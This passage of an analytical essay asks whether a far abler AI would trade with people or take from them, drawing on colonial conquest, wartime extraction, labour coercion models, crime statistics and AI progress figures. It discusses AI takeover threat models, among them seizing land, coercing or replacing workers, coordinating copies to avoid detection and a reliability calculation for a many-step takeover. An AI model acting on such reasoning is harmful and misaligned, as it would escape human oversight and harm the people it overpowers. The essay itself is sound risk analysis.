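Assadi considers Tasmania, an island south of mainland Australia, the hardest case for his own argument because it is the most plausible example he knows of in which taking everything was clearly rational. Rising seas cut the island off about 12,000 years ago, and its people had no metal tools. He says the British could not have negotiated with the Tasmanians because there were no authorities to negotiate with.

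The British settled in Tasmania in 1803, when the island probably had several thousand Aboriginal inhabitants. There was violence from the beginning, but the main war did not start until the mid-1820s. The colonists were much better armed throughout, but over time they became more numerous and wanted land for sheep. The colonial population grew from about 2,000 in 1817 to about 24,000 in 1830, and the government gave settlers large areas of the grassland where Aboriginal people hunted.

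So Europeans switched to taking land on a large scale without a comparable jump in skill. The land became more valuable to the colonists, while the people living on it had little to sell that sheep farmers wanted. The equivalent in the proofs example is the mechanic's energy becoming worth more to the AI than his repairs.

The war killed more than 200 colonists and probably between 600 and 1,000 Aboriginal people. Force was also an inefficient way to end it. In 1830, the governor, George Arthur, sent about 2,200 men in a line across the settled districts to drive the remaining Aboriginal people into a peninsula. The operation cost about £30,000, and the men captured two people.

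Negotiation achieved more. Arthur employed George Augustus Robinson, a builder, to make contact with the survivors. Robinson travelled through the island with Aboriginal guides and persuaded most of the survivors to come in peacefully. On the last day of 1831, two leaders, Tongerlongeter and Montpelliatta, agreed to stop fighting, and a week later they came into Hobart with 24 of their people. Assadi is therefore wrong that there was nobody to negotiate with. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that the survivors believed they had made an agreement with the government and would be able to return to their country.

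Instead, the government kept about 200 of them on Flinders Island, off the north-east coast, where most died, many from disease. Only 47 were alive when the government closed the settlement in 1847. Arthur later told his superiors in London that it had been a great mistake not to make a treaty when the colony began.

Aboriginal Tasmanians lost almost everything, but they did not disappear. Thousands of people today descend from them, many through women who lived with seal hunters on nearby islands. An early treaty might have given the colony most of the land more cheaply and with far fewer deaths. But it might have left Aboriginal people with only a little more land than they ended up with, as treaties often did in North America.

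### Mexico and Peru

In Mexico and Peru, small groups of Spaniards turned to force almost as soon as they arrived. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and in August 1521 he captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he seized the Inca emperor Atahualpa in November 1532. People who expect a powerful AI to take over often mention these conquests, because in each a small force with better weapons and a plan overcame an empire of millions.

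Steel swords, armour and horses gave the Spaniards a large advantage in close fighting. Tens of thousands of Tlaxcalans and other enemies of the Aztecs also fought beside the Spaniards at the siege of Tenochtitlan, greatly outnumbering them. In Peru, Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother, and supporters of the losing side helped the invaders. Without such help, the Spaniards would probably have failed. They had tried to hold Tenochtitlan with a smaller force in 1520, and its people drove them out with heavy losses.

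Smallpox also helped the Spanish. It reached Tenochtitlan in the autumn of 1520 and killed the new emperor, Cuitláhuac, after he had ruled for about 80 days. An epidemic may also have killed Atahualpa's father, whose death led to the civil war. The Spanish did not plan these epidemics, so they are weak evidence of what superior skill can achieve, though an AI that could make a disease would not need to rely on luck.

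The captive Inca emperor Atahualpa offered to fill a room with gold and two more with silver in exchange for his freedom, and his subjects delivered several tonnes of each. Pizarro took the metal and had him killed in 1533. The ransom had kept Atahualpa alive for a few months, but once he had paid it, his captors had more to gain by killing him than by holding him.

Some conquered peoples kept much more. Tlaxcala governed many of its own affairs for centuries under the Spanish crown, which had promised it privileges in return for its help. Many other communities kept their land, at least for a time, because the Spaniards needed people to farm it and pay tribute.

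In southern Chile, the Spaniards used the same weapons against the Mapuche but failed to conquer them in almost a century of fighting. The Mapuche had no emperor to capture and no capital to besiege, and they learned to fight on horseback. In 1641, Spain made a treaty that recognised their independence south of the Biobío River. The Mapuche kept most of that territory until the 1880s, when the Chilean army occupied it with modern rifles, railways and telegraph lines.

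## What force has been able to extract from people

How much a conqueror gains by force depends on how much value the seized property keeps. Pizarro could melt down the Inca emperor's gold and lose little of its value. But a factory is worth far less if the people who know how to run it have fled, and a bank is worth almost nothing once nobody trusts it.

### Whether conquest pays

Norman Angell, an English journalist, argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest no longer paid. He thought the wealth of industrial countries rested on credit and contracts, which a conqueror would destroy by confiscating property. The damage would reach the conqueror's own country, whose banks had lent money to the victims. A conqueror who left property with its owners would avoid this damage but gain nothing. Angell also noted that Belgian government bonds paying 3 per cent sold for 96 when German ones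 sold for 82, so investors evidently did not think a small army made Belgium a worse risk.

Germany invaded Belgium four years later. Angell had said such a war would be unprofitable, not that nobody would start one, so the invasion doesn't refute him. But his argument leaves out a third course, in which a conqueror could let people keep their property and take a large part of what they earn from it.

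In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) studied conquerors who tried to exploit the societies they controlled, including Germany in both world wars, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union in Eastern Europe. He concluded that a ruthless invader can exploit an industrial society by repressing opposition and forcing the defeated to collaborate. He estimated that an unwilling vassal adds about half as much to a conqueror's economic strength as a committed ally would.

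France supplied about half of what Germany extracted from occupied western Europe in the Second World War, although Liberman found that the Netherlands, Belgium and Norway gave up larger shares of their income. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White, 2006) reports that Germany charged France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the occupation, far more than the occupation cost. This came to 400 million francs a day at the exchange rate Germany imposed, or about 146 billion a year, when France's annual output was around 400 billion. The rate also overvalued German money by half or more, which made French goods cheap for the occupiers.

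The French government raised the francs through taxes, borrowing and printing money, in roughly equal parts, and the Germans spent them on French goods. The payments took about 37 per cent of French output in 1941 and 1942, and 55.5 per cent in 1943. The true shares were somewhat lower, because the output figures leave out a large black market. Occhino and colleagues estimate that the payments burdened the French as much as losing 16 per cent of their consumption for twenty years.

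Germany also looted France, mostly in 1940. One estimate puts the loot at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices, while the payments came to 479 billion after adjusting for wartime inflation, so extortion brought in about three times as much as looting. German leaders at first expected a short war and planned to turn France back into a mainly agricultural country. Once their campaign in Russia stalled, they wanted French factories working, much as Olson's bandit stops plundering when he expects to stay.

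Liberman also thinks, contrary to Angell, that economic development makes people easier to exploit. People in a modern city depend on wages, ration cards and electricity, all of which an occupier can cut off. They also have more to lose by resisting. West Europeans contributed far more per person to the German war effort than Poles or Ukrainians did, partly because they produced more to begin with. The French economy shrank under occupation, which Liberman blames on a shortage of raw materials rather than on resistance.

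White's *The Long Shadow of Vichy* likewise attributes the steady flow of resources to collaboration by French political and business leaders and passive acceptance by most other people. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, some leaders handed over more money and workers than the armistice required because they expected Britain to surrender quickly in 1941 and wanted a better place in Hitler's Europe. Germany could therefore extract more because people thought its power would last.

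Liberman's conclusion holds only under certain conditions. An invader restrained by its voters, allies or conscience may get much less. When France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main coal region, in 1923, miners and railwaymen refused to work for them for about eight months, and the German government paid people to keep refusing. An invader must also hold the territory long enough to recover what it spent, and must want income from it more than strategic advantage.

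Alex Danchev, reviewing the book in Times Higher Education (*Vassals can be good for you*, 1996), objects that this idea of profit is too narrow. Germany's conquests brought in tribute, but they also brought other powers into wars that Germany lost. Liberman had already made the same point, writing that such outside opposition makes most expansion dangerous and unprofitable. On his evidence, force worked well against the victims but failed against their allies. That is little comfort to people facing an AI with a decisive strategic advantage, since it could beat the allies too.

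### Economies that run on knowledge

Occupied France mostly supplied things an inspector could count, such as coal, lorries and wheat. The political scientist Stephen Brooks argued in *Producing Security* (2005) that the richest economies have since become harder to exploit. More of their wealth comes from new ideas, which people may stop having under an occupier, and from production spread across many countries. A conqueror who captured an aircraft assembly plant might find that the engines came from one foreign country and the software from another.

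The argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it by occupying such an economy for several years. Skilled people can leave, although they would have nowhere to go if an AI controlled the whole world. Russia's digital minister said in late 2022 that about 100,000 computing specialists, roughly a tenth of the industry, had gone abroad that year and not come back.

States still take territory. Attempts to conquer whole countries have become rare since 1945, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began as one. The political scientist Dan Altman found in 2020 that attempts to seize parts of countries remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Attackers now tend to take a small area with few people and no garrison, hoping that the owner won't think it worth a war. Thompson's AI could get away with small thefts for the same reason.

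### When workers are scarce

A conqueror may want people's labour more than their goods. In 1970 the economist Evsey Domar proposed an explanation for why landowners forced peasants to work in some places and paid them in others. He said a country could have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who did no work, but never all three.

Suppose a peasant can grow 10 sacks of grain a year and needs 4 to live. If empty land is available, he won't work on an estate for less than the 10 he could grow on his own, which leaves the landowner nothing. But if the law ties the peasant to the estate, the landowner can feed him 4 sacks and keep 6, less whatever it takes to guard him.

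If the population then grows until no empty land remains, peasants compete for work and wages fall to about 4 sacks. The landowner can now get the same labour for the same grain without guards, so he has no reason to force anyone. On Domar's account, the gain from forced labour comes from the difference between what a worker would earn if free and the cost of keeping him alive.

German policy towards captured Soviet soldiers fits this well. About two million of the more than three million taken in 1941 had died by February 1942, most from hunger, cold and disease. German leaders expected to win quickly and saw little use for the prisoners. As the war continued and German workers went to the front, the regime began putting the survivors to work. By 1944 it had more than seven million foreign workers, many of them forced. Its power over a prisoner was no greater in 1944 than in 1941, but it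 needed his work more. Racism also mattered, since Germany treated British and American prisoners far better.

The aftermath of the Black Death seems to contradict Domar. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* recounts the objection that the plague made labour scarce in the mid-fourteenth century, yet serfdom declined in western Europe because peasants could move to vacant farms. In eastern Europe, serfdom later grew stronger as population fell. Records from more than 11,000 Bohemian villages in 1757 show that lords demanded more forced labour where land was plentiful relative to workers, as Domar would have predicted.

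### What a threat does to a worker's terms

The model in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011) can account for both outcomes. Domar's peasant cannot leave because the state returns him if he runs, but in this model each employer must make leaving unattractive himself. He spends money on force, such as guards, weapons or influence over the local courts, and offers the worker a contract. She can refuse, but he will hurt her before she gets away. If her best alternative is worth 20 to her and he can inflict harm worth 15, she will accept any terms worth at least 5.

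The contract rewards her if the work succeeds and may punish her if it fails. More effort makes success more likely. Let a be the chance of success, g the amount of force, χ(g) a formula for how its cost rises, and η a number that is higher where law or technology makes force expensive. The employer adds force until

$$\eta\,\chi'(g) = a.$$

The left-hand side is what one more unit of force costs him. That unit lets him cut the reward for success by one unit. He pays the reward only a fraction a of the time, so he saves a on average.

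Effort and coercion therefore reinforce each other. A threat that lets the employer cut a reward by 10 saves him 5 on average if the worker's effort succeeds half the time, and 9 if it succeeds nine times in ten. Paying less for each success makes him want more of them, so he demands more effort. There is some evidence for this from the American South. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that rural black Southerners worked 28 to 37 per cent fewer hours per head after slavery ended.

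The worker still always loses more from coercion than the employer gains. If she had savings, she could pay him not to coerce her, and both would be better off, but in the model she has none. Similarly, people could not pay off a very strong AI if they owned too little.

In this model, a worker with better alternatives suffers less coercion. The employer has to give her more for each success, so he settles for less effort from her, and force saves him less. If her alternative improves by 5 and he responds by using 2 units less force, she is 7 better off. Workers under coercion therefore have good reason to learn skills they could use elsewhere. They also have reason to avoid becoming more useful to their employer, or even to sabotage his equipment.

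Rebel armies also struggle to hold able people by force. *The economics of child soldiering* (Blattman, 2010) summarises a theory Blattman developed with Bernd Beber, in which able recruits have good alternatives and run away if a commander coerces them. Threats therefore work only on less able people, which helps explain why some groups kidnap children. Similarly, when Germany began drafting workers from occupied France in 1943, many young men fled to the hills, and some of them joined the armed resistance.

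In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, labour scarcity encourages coercion by raising the price of what workers produce, which makes their effort worth more. It also discourages coercion by raising what workers could earn elsewhere. If scarcity makes a worker's output worth 10 more and raises what she could earn elsewhere by 15, employers coerce less. If it raises her outside earnings by only 3, they coerce more. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that towns gave western European peasants somewhere to go after the Black Death. Eastern Europe had fewer and weaker towns, and western buyers were pushing up the price of its grain.

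Coercion can also start abruptly. In an extension of the model, the employer must pay a fixed cost before he can use any force, so he uses either none or a substantial amount. Suppose that forcing Domar's peasant to work saves a landowner 6 sacks a year, and that a troop of guards costs 600 sacks a year however many peasants it watches. The landowner pays wages if he has 99 peasants and forces them all to work if he has 101. He reaches this switching point because his estate has grown, though his guards are no better at their job.

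### Pain, rewards and careful work

Force is also more effective for some kinds of work than others. Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, distinguishes work that mostly takes effort from work that mostly takes care. Pain can make a man dig faster, and an overseer can easily see when he stops. Fear does much less to make a potter careful, and a flaw in a pot may not show until it cracks. Fenoaltea uses this distinction to explain why some slaveholders in antiquity and the New World relied on punishment while others offered rewards and eventual freedom. Even galleys needed skilled rowers for the better arrangement of oars, and some captains used free crews for it.

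Acemoglu and Wolitzky explain the same pattern differently. If careful work depends on skills that are useful only to the current employer, a coerced worker avoids learning them because her employer would coerce her more if she had them. Under either explanation, an AI that wanted careful human work would have a reason to pay for it.

But a coercer can use rewards too. Soviet police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937 and put him to work in a prison design bureau, where he and other prisoners developed the Tu-2 bomber. The prisoners ate and slept much better than people in the labour camps, and they could hope for release if their designs succeeded. They could also be sent back to the camps. The work was highly skilled, and the reward was partial relief from a punishment the state had imposed.

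The figures below are invented and use Domar's sacks of grain as the unit. They show how the gain from forcing one person to work can change while the coercer's strength stays the same.

| Kind of work and setting | Wage saved | Food | Guarding | Output lost through carelessness | Gain from coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digging, with empty land nearby | 10 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Digging, in a crowded country | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
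| Digging, near a border that is easy to cross | 10 | 4 | 7 | 0 | −1 |
| Fine pottery, with empty land nearby | 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 | −2 |

All four employers could beat the worker in a fight, but only one gains by forcing him to work. So there is probably no single level of strength above which coercion is profitable for every kind of labour. An employer might do best to force people to dig and pay them to make pots.

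An AI could change these figures by supervising workers better than guards can. Guards have to sleep and can take bribes, while a program could watch every worker through cameras at little cost. If it could also spot each careless movement, the potter in the last row would yield a gain of nearly 6. But an AI that could judge pottery work that well might soon be able to make the pots itself. The free wage for potters would then fall, which would reduce the gain from forcing anyone to do the work. A very able AI might therefore have little reason to keep many slaves, though it could still have reason to take people's land.

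### If machines do the work

One reply to Garett Jones applies this reasoning to war between states. The United States could perhaps conquer Mexico, but most of what Mexico produces comes from the work of its people, who are hard to control, and the war would ruin a valuable trading partner. If AI systems could do every job, human work would be worth no more than the cost of running a machine that did the same. People would live on income from land, mines and other property, which is easier to steal than work. A conqueror could kill the inhabitants, run their property with copies of its own AIs, and still keep most of the trade.

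Suppose a country produces 100 a year. Conquering it would cost 300, which the attacker could otherwise invest at 5 per cent to earn 15 a year. Conquest would also end trade worth 5 a year to the attacker, so it pays only if it brings in more than 20 a year. If the inhabitants flee or refuse to work, the attacker might get only 10 a year from the mines and fields. But if machines could replace the inhabitants and produce the same 100 at a running cost of 20, the attacker would get 80 a year.

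The attacker could also have profited without machines if the inhabitants had collaborated. At the rate France paid in 1941, they would have handed over 37 a year. So ruthless conquerors could already profit since Angell's day, and machine labour would free them from needing the inhabitants' cooperation. The French had some protection because Germany wanted them alive and at work. People whom machines had replaced would lose that protection, as they do when an AI's income after plunder exceeds what it could raise by taxing them.

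Machine labour would also make peaceful investment more profitable, at least for a time. If the 300 could earn 20 per cent a year in new factories at home, conquest would have to bring in more than 65 a year to be worthwhile. At 30 per cent, the threshold would rise to 95, and even the country run by machines would not be worth attacking. States might therefore do better to build at home until they ran short of land, energy or minerals, after which the danger of conquest would be greater.

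The victor would also have to capture the property in working order. In 1941 the Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 large factories east, out of the German army's reach, and blew up its dam on the Dnieper. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that the makers of Taiwan's most advanced chips, and of the machines that produce them, could disable those machines remotely if China invaded. Land and ore are harder to destroy, so conquest would be more tempting if the main shortage were land than if it were chips.

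Machine labour would not necessarily make an attack more likely to succeed, because defenders would have it too. A richer prize would not by itself make war inevitable either. By Fearon's reasoning, both sides would still prefer a settlement to the damage of a war, so a weak state might pay more tribute instead of being invaded.

Oil states offer a rough test because most of their income comes from the ground rather than from their citizens' work. If that were enough to make conquest profitable, their neighbours should attack them often. The political scientist Emily Meierding argues in *The Oil Wars Myth* (2020) that states have very rarely gone to war to seize oil. She names four obstacles: fighting damages the wells, local people resist the occupier, other countries retaliate, and foreign oil companies are reluctant to invest. A conqueror with machine labour could overcome local resistance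 more easily and might not need the companies' expertise, but it would still face damage and retaliation.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990 and overran it in roughly two days. Kuwait had about a tenth of the world's known oil reserves. An American-led coalition drove Iraq out seven months later, and the retreating Iraqi army set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Iraq was easily strong enough to take Kuwait, but to keep it, Iraq would have had to defeat the coalition as well.

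## How far differences among people predict what a far abler AI would do

Most conquerors won because they had better weapons, more money or divided opponents. They were rarely much cleverer than the people they conquered. The dispute about AI largely concerns skill at planning, inventing and persuading, and people differ in these skills too. If greater ability turned people from trade to force, the ablest people should use force more than others do.

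### What able people do under different rules

Baumol (1990) argues in *Entrepreneurship* that every society has ingenious people looking for ways to add to their wealth, power and prestige, and that what they do depends heavily on what their society rewards. A Roman of high rank could respectably grow rich from land, moneylending or public office, but not from trade or manufacturing. Cicero, an honest governor of the province of Cilicia in 51 and 50 BC, still came home with 2.2 million sesterces. He had once said that 600,000 a year would pay for a life of luxury.

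In imperial China, the best route to wealth was an examination in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. Under the Song dynasty it took place every three years, and only a few hundred people passed each time. Those who became officials earned small salaries, which they supplemented by squeezing money out of the people they governed.

In early medieval Europe, barons got rich by seizing each other's land and castles, and much invention went into helping them. Builders replaced wooden castles with stone ones, then square towers with round ones, which had no corners for attackers to dig under. By the end of the eleventh century, towns had won protection from arbitrary taxes and confiscation, and the Church was trying to limit private war. Water mills spread quickly, and Cistercian monks built many of them. The Hundred Years' War then made fighting profitable again, and companies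 of mercenaries roamed Europe.

Able men moved between force and business as the rewards changed, which fits Barnett's view that good rules can make honest work the better choice. But private war declined partly because kings became strong enough to stop it, and an AI that no government could restrain would be in the position of the king rather than the barons. Baumol relied on historians' published accounts, and says his cases suggest his conclusion but hardly prove it.

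Some of the taking he describes was legal and peaceful. In the twelfth century, the owner of a water mill went to court and won a ban on nearby mills powered by animals or people. Economists call this rent seeking, which means taking wealth that others produce, through lawsuits, bribes, taxes or force, instead of producing more.

### When ability pays more than in proportion

Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny (1991), in *The Allocation of Talent*, built a model of how people choose between producing and rent seeking. Someone with ability A can work for a wage in proportion to A, or he can start a firm and earn a profit of

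$$sAF(H) - wH.$$

Here s is the technology everybody shares, H is the amount of help the owner hires, F(H) describes how output rises with help, and w is the wage. Suppose a firm sells goods worth 100 and pays 80 in wages, leaving 20. An owner twice as able would sell 200 with the same staff and keep 120, six times as much. As an employee, he would have earned only twice as much.

Rent seeking works the same way in the model, because an abler official or general collects more with the same staff. An abler person also maximizes profit by hiring more help, so the ablest people choose whichever activity is easier to expand. If output rises with the square root of the help hired, and each person hires the most profitable amount, profit rises with the square of ability. If output instead rises with help to the power of two thirds, profit rises with the cube of ability. In the invented figures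 below, taking is easier to expand than producing.

| Ability (A) | Reward for producing (10A²) | Reward for taking (5A³) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 135 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

Both rewards rise smoothly with ability, but which one is larger switches at an ability of 2. If producing were easier to expand, the two columns would swap, so people below 2 would gain more by taking and the most able would gain more by producing. Greater ability therefore does not always favour force.

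Murphy and colleagues find that when rent seekers take a larger share of producers' profits, more people become rent seekers, but the ablest are the last to change. Their choice depends more on whether the law lets firms grow and stops officials from taking what they like. An AI that could not own property or make contracts would have trouble expanding an honest business, which is an argument for Barnett's proposal to give AIs those rights.

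In the model, each rent seeker is too small to affect how much there is to take. An AI that could take most of the world's wealth would run out of things to take, while production could keep growing. But it could use what it had seized to gain more, as the East India Company did in Bengal, so this limit would give it little reason to hold back.

Murphy and colleagues also tested whether economies grow faster when able people produce. They had no direct data on talent, so they compared the shares of college students taking engineering and law in 1970 with growth up to 1985. Across 91 countries, those where the engineering share was ten percentage points higher tended to grow about 0.5 points a year faster. Where the law share was ten points higher, growth tended to be 0.3 points slower, but that result could easily be chance. Both figures roughly doubled among the 55 countries with more than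 10,000 students, but the one for law was still not statistically significant.

When they controlled for investment, schooling, government spending and coups, the benefit of engineering disappeared in the full sample. In the smaller sample it fell by more than half, while the harm from law became barely statistically significant. This is weak evidence even about growth, because countries with many engineering students also invest more, and a lawyer may spend a career protecting other people's property.

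### Crimes that nobody catches

Criminal records give a more direct test of whether ability leads people to use force. In *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?*, Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012) studied 700,514 Swedish men born between 1961 and 1975. The army had tested their cognitive ability at about 18, on a nine-point scale with an average of 5. Men with higher scores had fewer convictions for violence, all the way up the scale. Among a large group of brothers in the data, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 and those with at least one averaged 3.8.

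When the researchers compared full brothers who had grown up together, the association fell by nearly half. Errors in the test explain some of that fall, but family background probably explains part of the original association.

This is some evidence against the idea that ability makes force more attractive, at least where the police are effective. But a clever offender may be harder to convict. If the most able men were as violent as other men but were convicted half as often, they would look half as violent in the records. The study also leaves out fraud, where ability may help most. Stewart-Williams, in *Smarter People Commit Less Crime*, describes a study of more than 20,000 Finnish men in which offending fell steadily as IQ rose, across many kinds of crime. That study also used criminal records, and it followed the men only to the age of 21.

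Instead of relying on convictions, researchers can ask people what crimes they have committed. For *Criminal Genius* (2016), Oleson surveyed 465 people with an average IQ of 148.7 and 756 others with an average of 115.4 on 72 offences. According to the criminologist David Farrington, Oleson concluded that the high-IQ group reported more offences and was more likely to escape detection and punishment. But self-reports are inaccurate too. *Labeling and intergenerational transmission of crime* notes that people tend to leave out fraud and exaggerate violence.

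The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen made it possible to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. Andersen lost its reputation in late 2001 over the accounts of its client Enron, and its other clients had to find new auditors. The new auditors had strong reasons to look for old frauds, since they could be blamed for missing one. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, compared the frauds that came to light at Andersen's clients with those at other large American companies. Their data for 1998 to 2000 cover 483 Andersen clients and 1,792 other firms, and Andersen's clients showed no more signs of fraud than the rest.

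Suppose investigators exposed three frauds per hundred Andersen clients and one per hundred other firms. If both groups cheated equally often and investigators found every fraud among Andersen's clients, then only a third of frauds normally come to light. Dyck and colleagues found roughly that share. They estimate that 10 per cent of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a margin of error from 7 to 14 per cent.

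The true rate could be higher, because the new auditors probably missed some frauds. As Zingales told Fortune (2023), researchers can observe only the crimes that somebody catches. But these cases ended in settlements, so no court established that anyone had meant to deceive.

Barnett and Byrnes disagree about how often an able agent would find a crime worth committing. Large companies employ skilled people and have much to gain from honest business, yet in one study about one in ten apparently cheated in a given year. That would be an alarming rate among AIs if some of their crimes could kill millions. But most of the fraud in the study involved misleading investors, which can benefit a manager even when his company loses. The study also doesn't measure managers' ability, so it can't show whether more able managers cheat more.

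### Outside the human range

All this evidence comes from a narrow range of ability. Suppose the rewards for producing and taking were those in the table, and everybody had an ability between 1 and 1.5. A researcher could study millions of people and find that producing was more rewarding than taking for every one of them. He might notice that the advantage shrank as ability rose, from twice the reward of taking at an ability of 1 to a third more at 1.5. But the advantage could shrink in the same way over this range even if taking never became more rewarding, so he could not tell whether somebody with an ability of 10 would do better by taking.

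No human has been able enough to defeat a modern state alone. The cleverest man in Sweden is much weaker than the Swedish police. His choices are evidence of how ability affects the behavior of someone whom others can punish, but an AI with a decisive strategic advantage could not be punished. Some rulers could not be punished either, but usually because of their armies more than their talent.

An AI could also run as many copies of itself as it had computers for. Murphy and colleagues point out that a surgeon can operate for at most 16 hours a day, which limits what he can earn from his skill. An AI surgeon with enough robots could perform thousands of operations at once. But copying would also make crime easier to expand, so we can't tell from copying alone whether crime or trade would pay better.

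Working with copies of itself might reduce an AI's risk of being betrayed by a fellow conspirator. If ten people each have an independent 5 per cent chance of giving a plot away, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them will. Ten copies of one AI might be no more likely to give it away than a single copy, if they share the same goals, which Barnett doubts. But copies would also share weaknesses. People who caught one copy could look for the same behaviour in the others, and developers can run thousands of tests on a copy that no human employee would tolerate.

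### Why people keep rules

People may follow rules for reasons that an AI would not share. Byrnes thinks most people never look seriously for profitable crimes because they have an innate drive to do what looks good to people they respect. He suspects that if they spent months studying such crimes, as they might study a new field, they would find some with almost no chance of getting caught.

Byrnes's example is an acquaintance with no such scruples, who took too much credit for a project, became a professor and now runs research at a major university. One man's career is weak evidence, and Byrnes accepts that many people like this acquaintance are in prison. He attributes that to impulsiveness and a dislike of boring details, which an AI might not have.

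Barnett replied that people's social behaviour comes mostly from culture. Nobody is born with property law, contracts or banks. Societies arrived at them by trial and error and kept them because they helped people cooperate. People came to feel that they ought to respect them only afterwards. He thinks the motives fixed by biology are simpler, such as preferring a room at 20 degrees to one at 10. He therefore expects rational AIs to develop motives similar to ours, at least when they face similar problems in similar situations.

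Byrnes answered that the two explanations are compatible. Culture can supply the rules while an innate drive makes people want to follow them, whatever they are. He thinks about 1 per cent of people lack this drive and the rest keep them in check, often to their own disadvantage. If 99 per cent lacked it, he would expect honest police forces, courts and tax offices to be much harder to maintain.

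Suppose a theft can succeed only if three officials all ignore it, and each decides independently. If 1 per cent of officials would ignore it, the chance that all three would is one in a million. If 99 per cent would, the chance is 97 per cent.

Selfish officials can still be useful if they benefit from being honest. The auditors who took over Andersen's clients had a selfish reason to expose fraud, and about three times as much fraud as usual came to light. That supports Barnett, because it suggests that good incentives can partly replace conscience. But somebody has to set up those incentives and watch the people who run them.

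Byrnes better explains why people obey a rule when nobody is looking. Barnett may well be right about how rules develop, but his prediction is weakest for the AIs that matter most here, those far abler than everyone around them. Such an AI would not be in a situation similar to ours, because it would not need others' cooperation as we do.

### How people treat other species

The difference between people and other animals may be a better guide to a very large gap in ability, and many animals have fared badly. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in 2018 that wild mammals make up about 4 per cent of all mammals by weight, people about 36 per cent and livestock about 60 per cent. Farmers keep livestock alive as long as that pays, and they have cleared much of the land that wild animals lived on.

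Barnett replies that people, unlike wild animals, can negotiate, but that reply holds only while an AI can gain something from an agreement with people. Some governments protect wild animals without any agreement, mostly because voters care about the animals. A misaligned AI might not care about people that way.

The history of our species also counts against a simple threshold of ability. Human brains are about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, and our species is roughly 300,000 years old. For most of that time, people were few and owned very little. Their hunting may have helped wipe out many large animals, but most of the growth in human numbers and wealth came in the last 10,000 years, after people began to farm. Their brains had changed little by then, but they had become stronger by building up knowledge and passing it on.

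So a species can be able enough to dominate the others long before it does. An AI might need much less time, because it could start with most of what people have written down.

People also have more influence over AIs than animals had over people, because they build AIs and can test them before using them. While that lasts, and while AIs can still face punishment, evidence from human societies is probably the better guide. The comparison with animals fits better if an AI no longer needs anything from people and has nothing to fear from them.

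### How fast an AI could pass its switching point

Barnett's hope that people could correct mistakes along the way depends on gradual progress, and most technologies do improve gradually. Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts looked for jumps in nearly forty technological trends. By 2020 they had found ten events that each clearly advanced some measure by more than a century's progress at its earlier rate. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, which in 1858 cut the time for a short message from more than a week to less than a day. They chose trends where they suspected a jump, so jumps are probably rarer among technologies in general.

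The atomic bomb was another of the ten. It released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as ordinary explosives, but what its owner could gain by force didn't grow by as much. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs until 1949, but it had only about nine in mid-1946, and destroying Soviet cities would not have given it control of the Soviet Union.

AI has been improving quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that a system can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports a length of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released late that year. The length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole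 period since 2019.

METR cut its figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent in March 2026. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure lengths above 16 hours, which the newest models had by then reached. Its tests are also weak evidence of whether an AI could run a factory or win a war.

Progress on a single test can look much more like a jump. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the best AI score at its release in March was 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that included memory-management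 features designed by OpenAI. Better tools could likewise make an AI much more dangerous without any change to the AI itself.

If a takeover requires many steps, steady gains in an AI's reliability can also steeply raise the returns to force. Suppose that a takeover needs 100 steps and that any mistake exposes it. An AI that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would succeed in only 0.6 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent reliability per step it would succeed in 37 per cent of attempts, and at 99.9 per cent it would succeed in 90 per cent.

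Honest work gains much less from the same improvement, because a worker can usually correct a mistake and carry on. If 95 per cent of steps succeed, repeating the failed ones adds only about 5 per cent to the work. The AI's income from trade might therefore hardly change while its chance of a successful takeover rose from almost zero to 90 per cent.

This could happen within a couple of years. If a system makes mistakes at a constant rate, doubling the length of task it can finish in half of its attempts means halving that rate. A system whose mistakes halved every four months, slower than METR's 89-day doubling time, would go from 95 to 99.9 per cent reliability in just under two years. The European Union took more than three years to bring its main AI law into force, from the first proposal in April 2021 to August 2024. Such a rapid shift in power would also make it harder to reach a bargain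 that both sides expected to last.

The calculation assumes that each step stays equally hard. But banks, power companies and laboratories would use their own AI systems to look for intruders, and if their defences improved as fast as the attacker, its chance of success might not rise. An AI gets closer to its switching point by improving faster than its opponents. METR's doubling times can't show whether that is happening, because they track how fast AI systems improve and not how fast defences do.

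## What present AI agents do when they can take instead of trade

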